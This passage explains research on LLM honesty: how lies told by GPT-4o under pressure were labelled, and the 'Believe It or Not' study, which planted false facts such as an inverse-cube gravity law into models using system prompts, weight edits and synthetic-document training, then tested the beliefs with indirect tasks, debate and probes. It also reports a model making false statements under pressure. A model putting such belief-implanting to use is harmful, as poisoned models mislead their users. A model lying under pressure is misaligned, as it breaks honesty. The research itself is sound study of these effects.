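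Two checks support the labels. On 150 examples, the automatic pipeline agreed with human labelling 86.4% of the time. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether its earlier statement had been true, its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time. The second check is weaker evidence than this figure suggests, because GPT-4o could recognise a falsehood by rereading the statement and comparing it with information from its training, without any access to why it had written the statement.

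### Facts planted by training

With ordinary facts, researchers have to guess what a model has learned. They can avoid this by planting a false fact and testing how widely it affects the model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025), mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and 24 invented facts, from plausible news to an inverse-cube law of gravity. They compared three ways to plant a fact: describing it in a persuasive system prompt, editing the model's weights directly, and training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbooks, in which the fact was true.

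"Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?" measures how deeply a model believes a fact implanted in it in three ways. The first is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The second is whether the model still treats the fact as true when challenged, for example when it is told that its training included something false, or when another model argues against the fact over four turns. The third uses probes to compare the model's representation of the fact with its representations of real facts.

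Direct editing did poorly throughout. Models given the system prompt applied the planted fact widely but often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on documents did best. They applied most of the planted facts and defended them in debate, and Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, seldom abandoned them when given more time to think. The researchers suspect that current training gives reasoning models little incentive to question their existing beliefs, so keeping the same answer after a long chain of reasoning may not be a very hard test.

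The trained model used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text. If a researcher gave it only one of these tasks, their conclusion about whether it believed the law would depend on which task they chose.

A standard truth probe, trained on general knowledge, usually classified the planted fact as true and the real one as false, whether a system prompt or training on documents had planted it. But models given the fact in a system prompt tended to abandon it when challenged. The probe may therefore have detected what was true according to the text so far, much as a fictional world can pass a test of coherence.

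Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to distinguish planted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and a probe could have detected traces of that style.

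It is reasonable to say that the models believed most of the facts planted by training on documents. They applied these facts in tasks that depended on them only indirectly and defended them when challenged, and the standard truth probe usually classified them as true. For the law of gravity, it is more accurate to list what the model did in each task, because a reader told that the model "believes" the law would expect the wrong answer in one of them.
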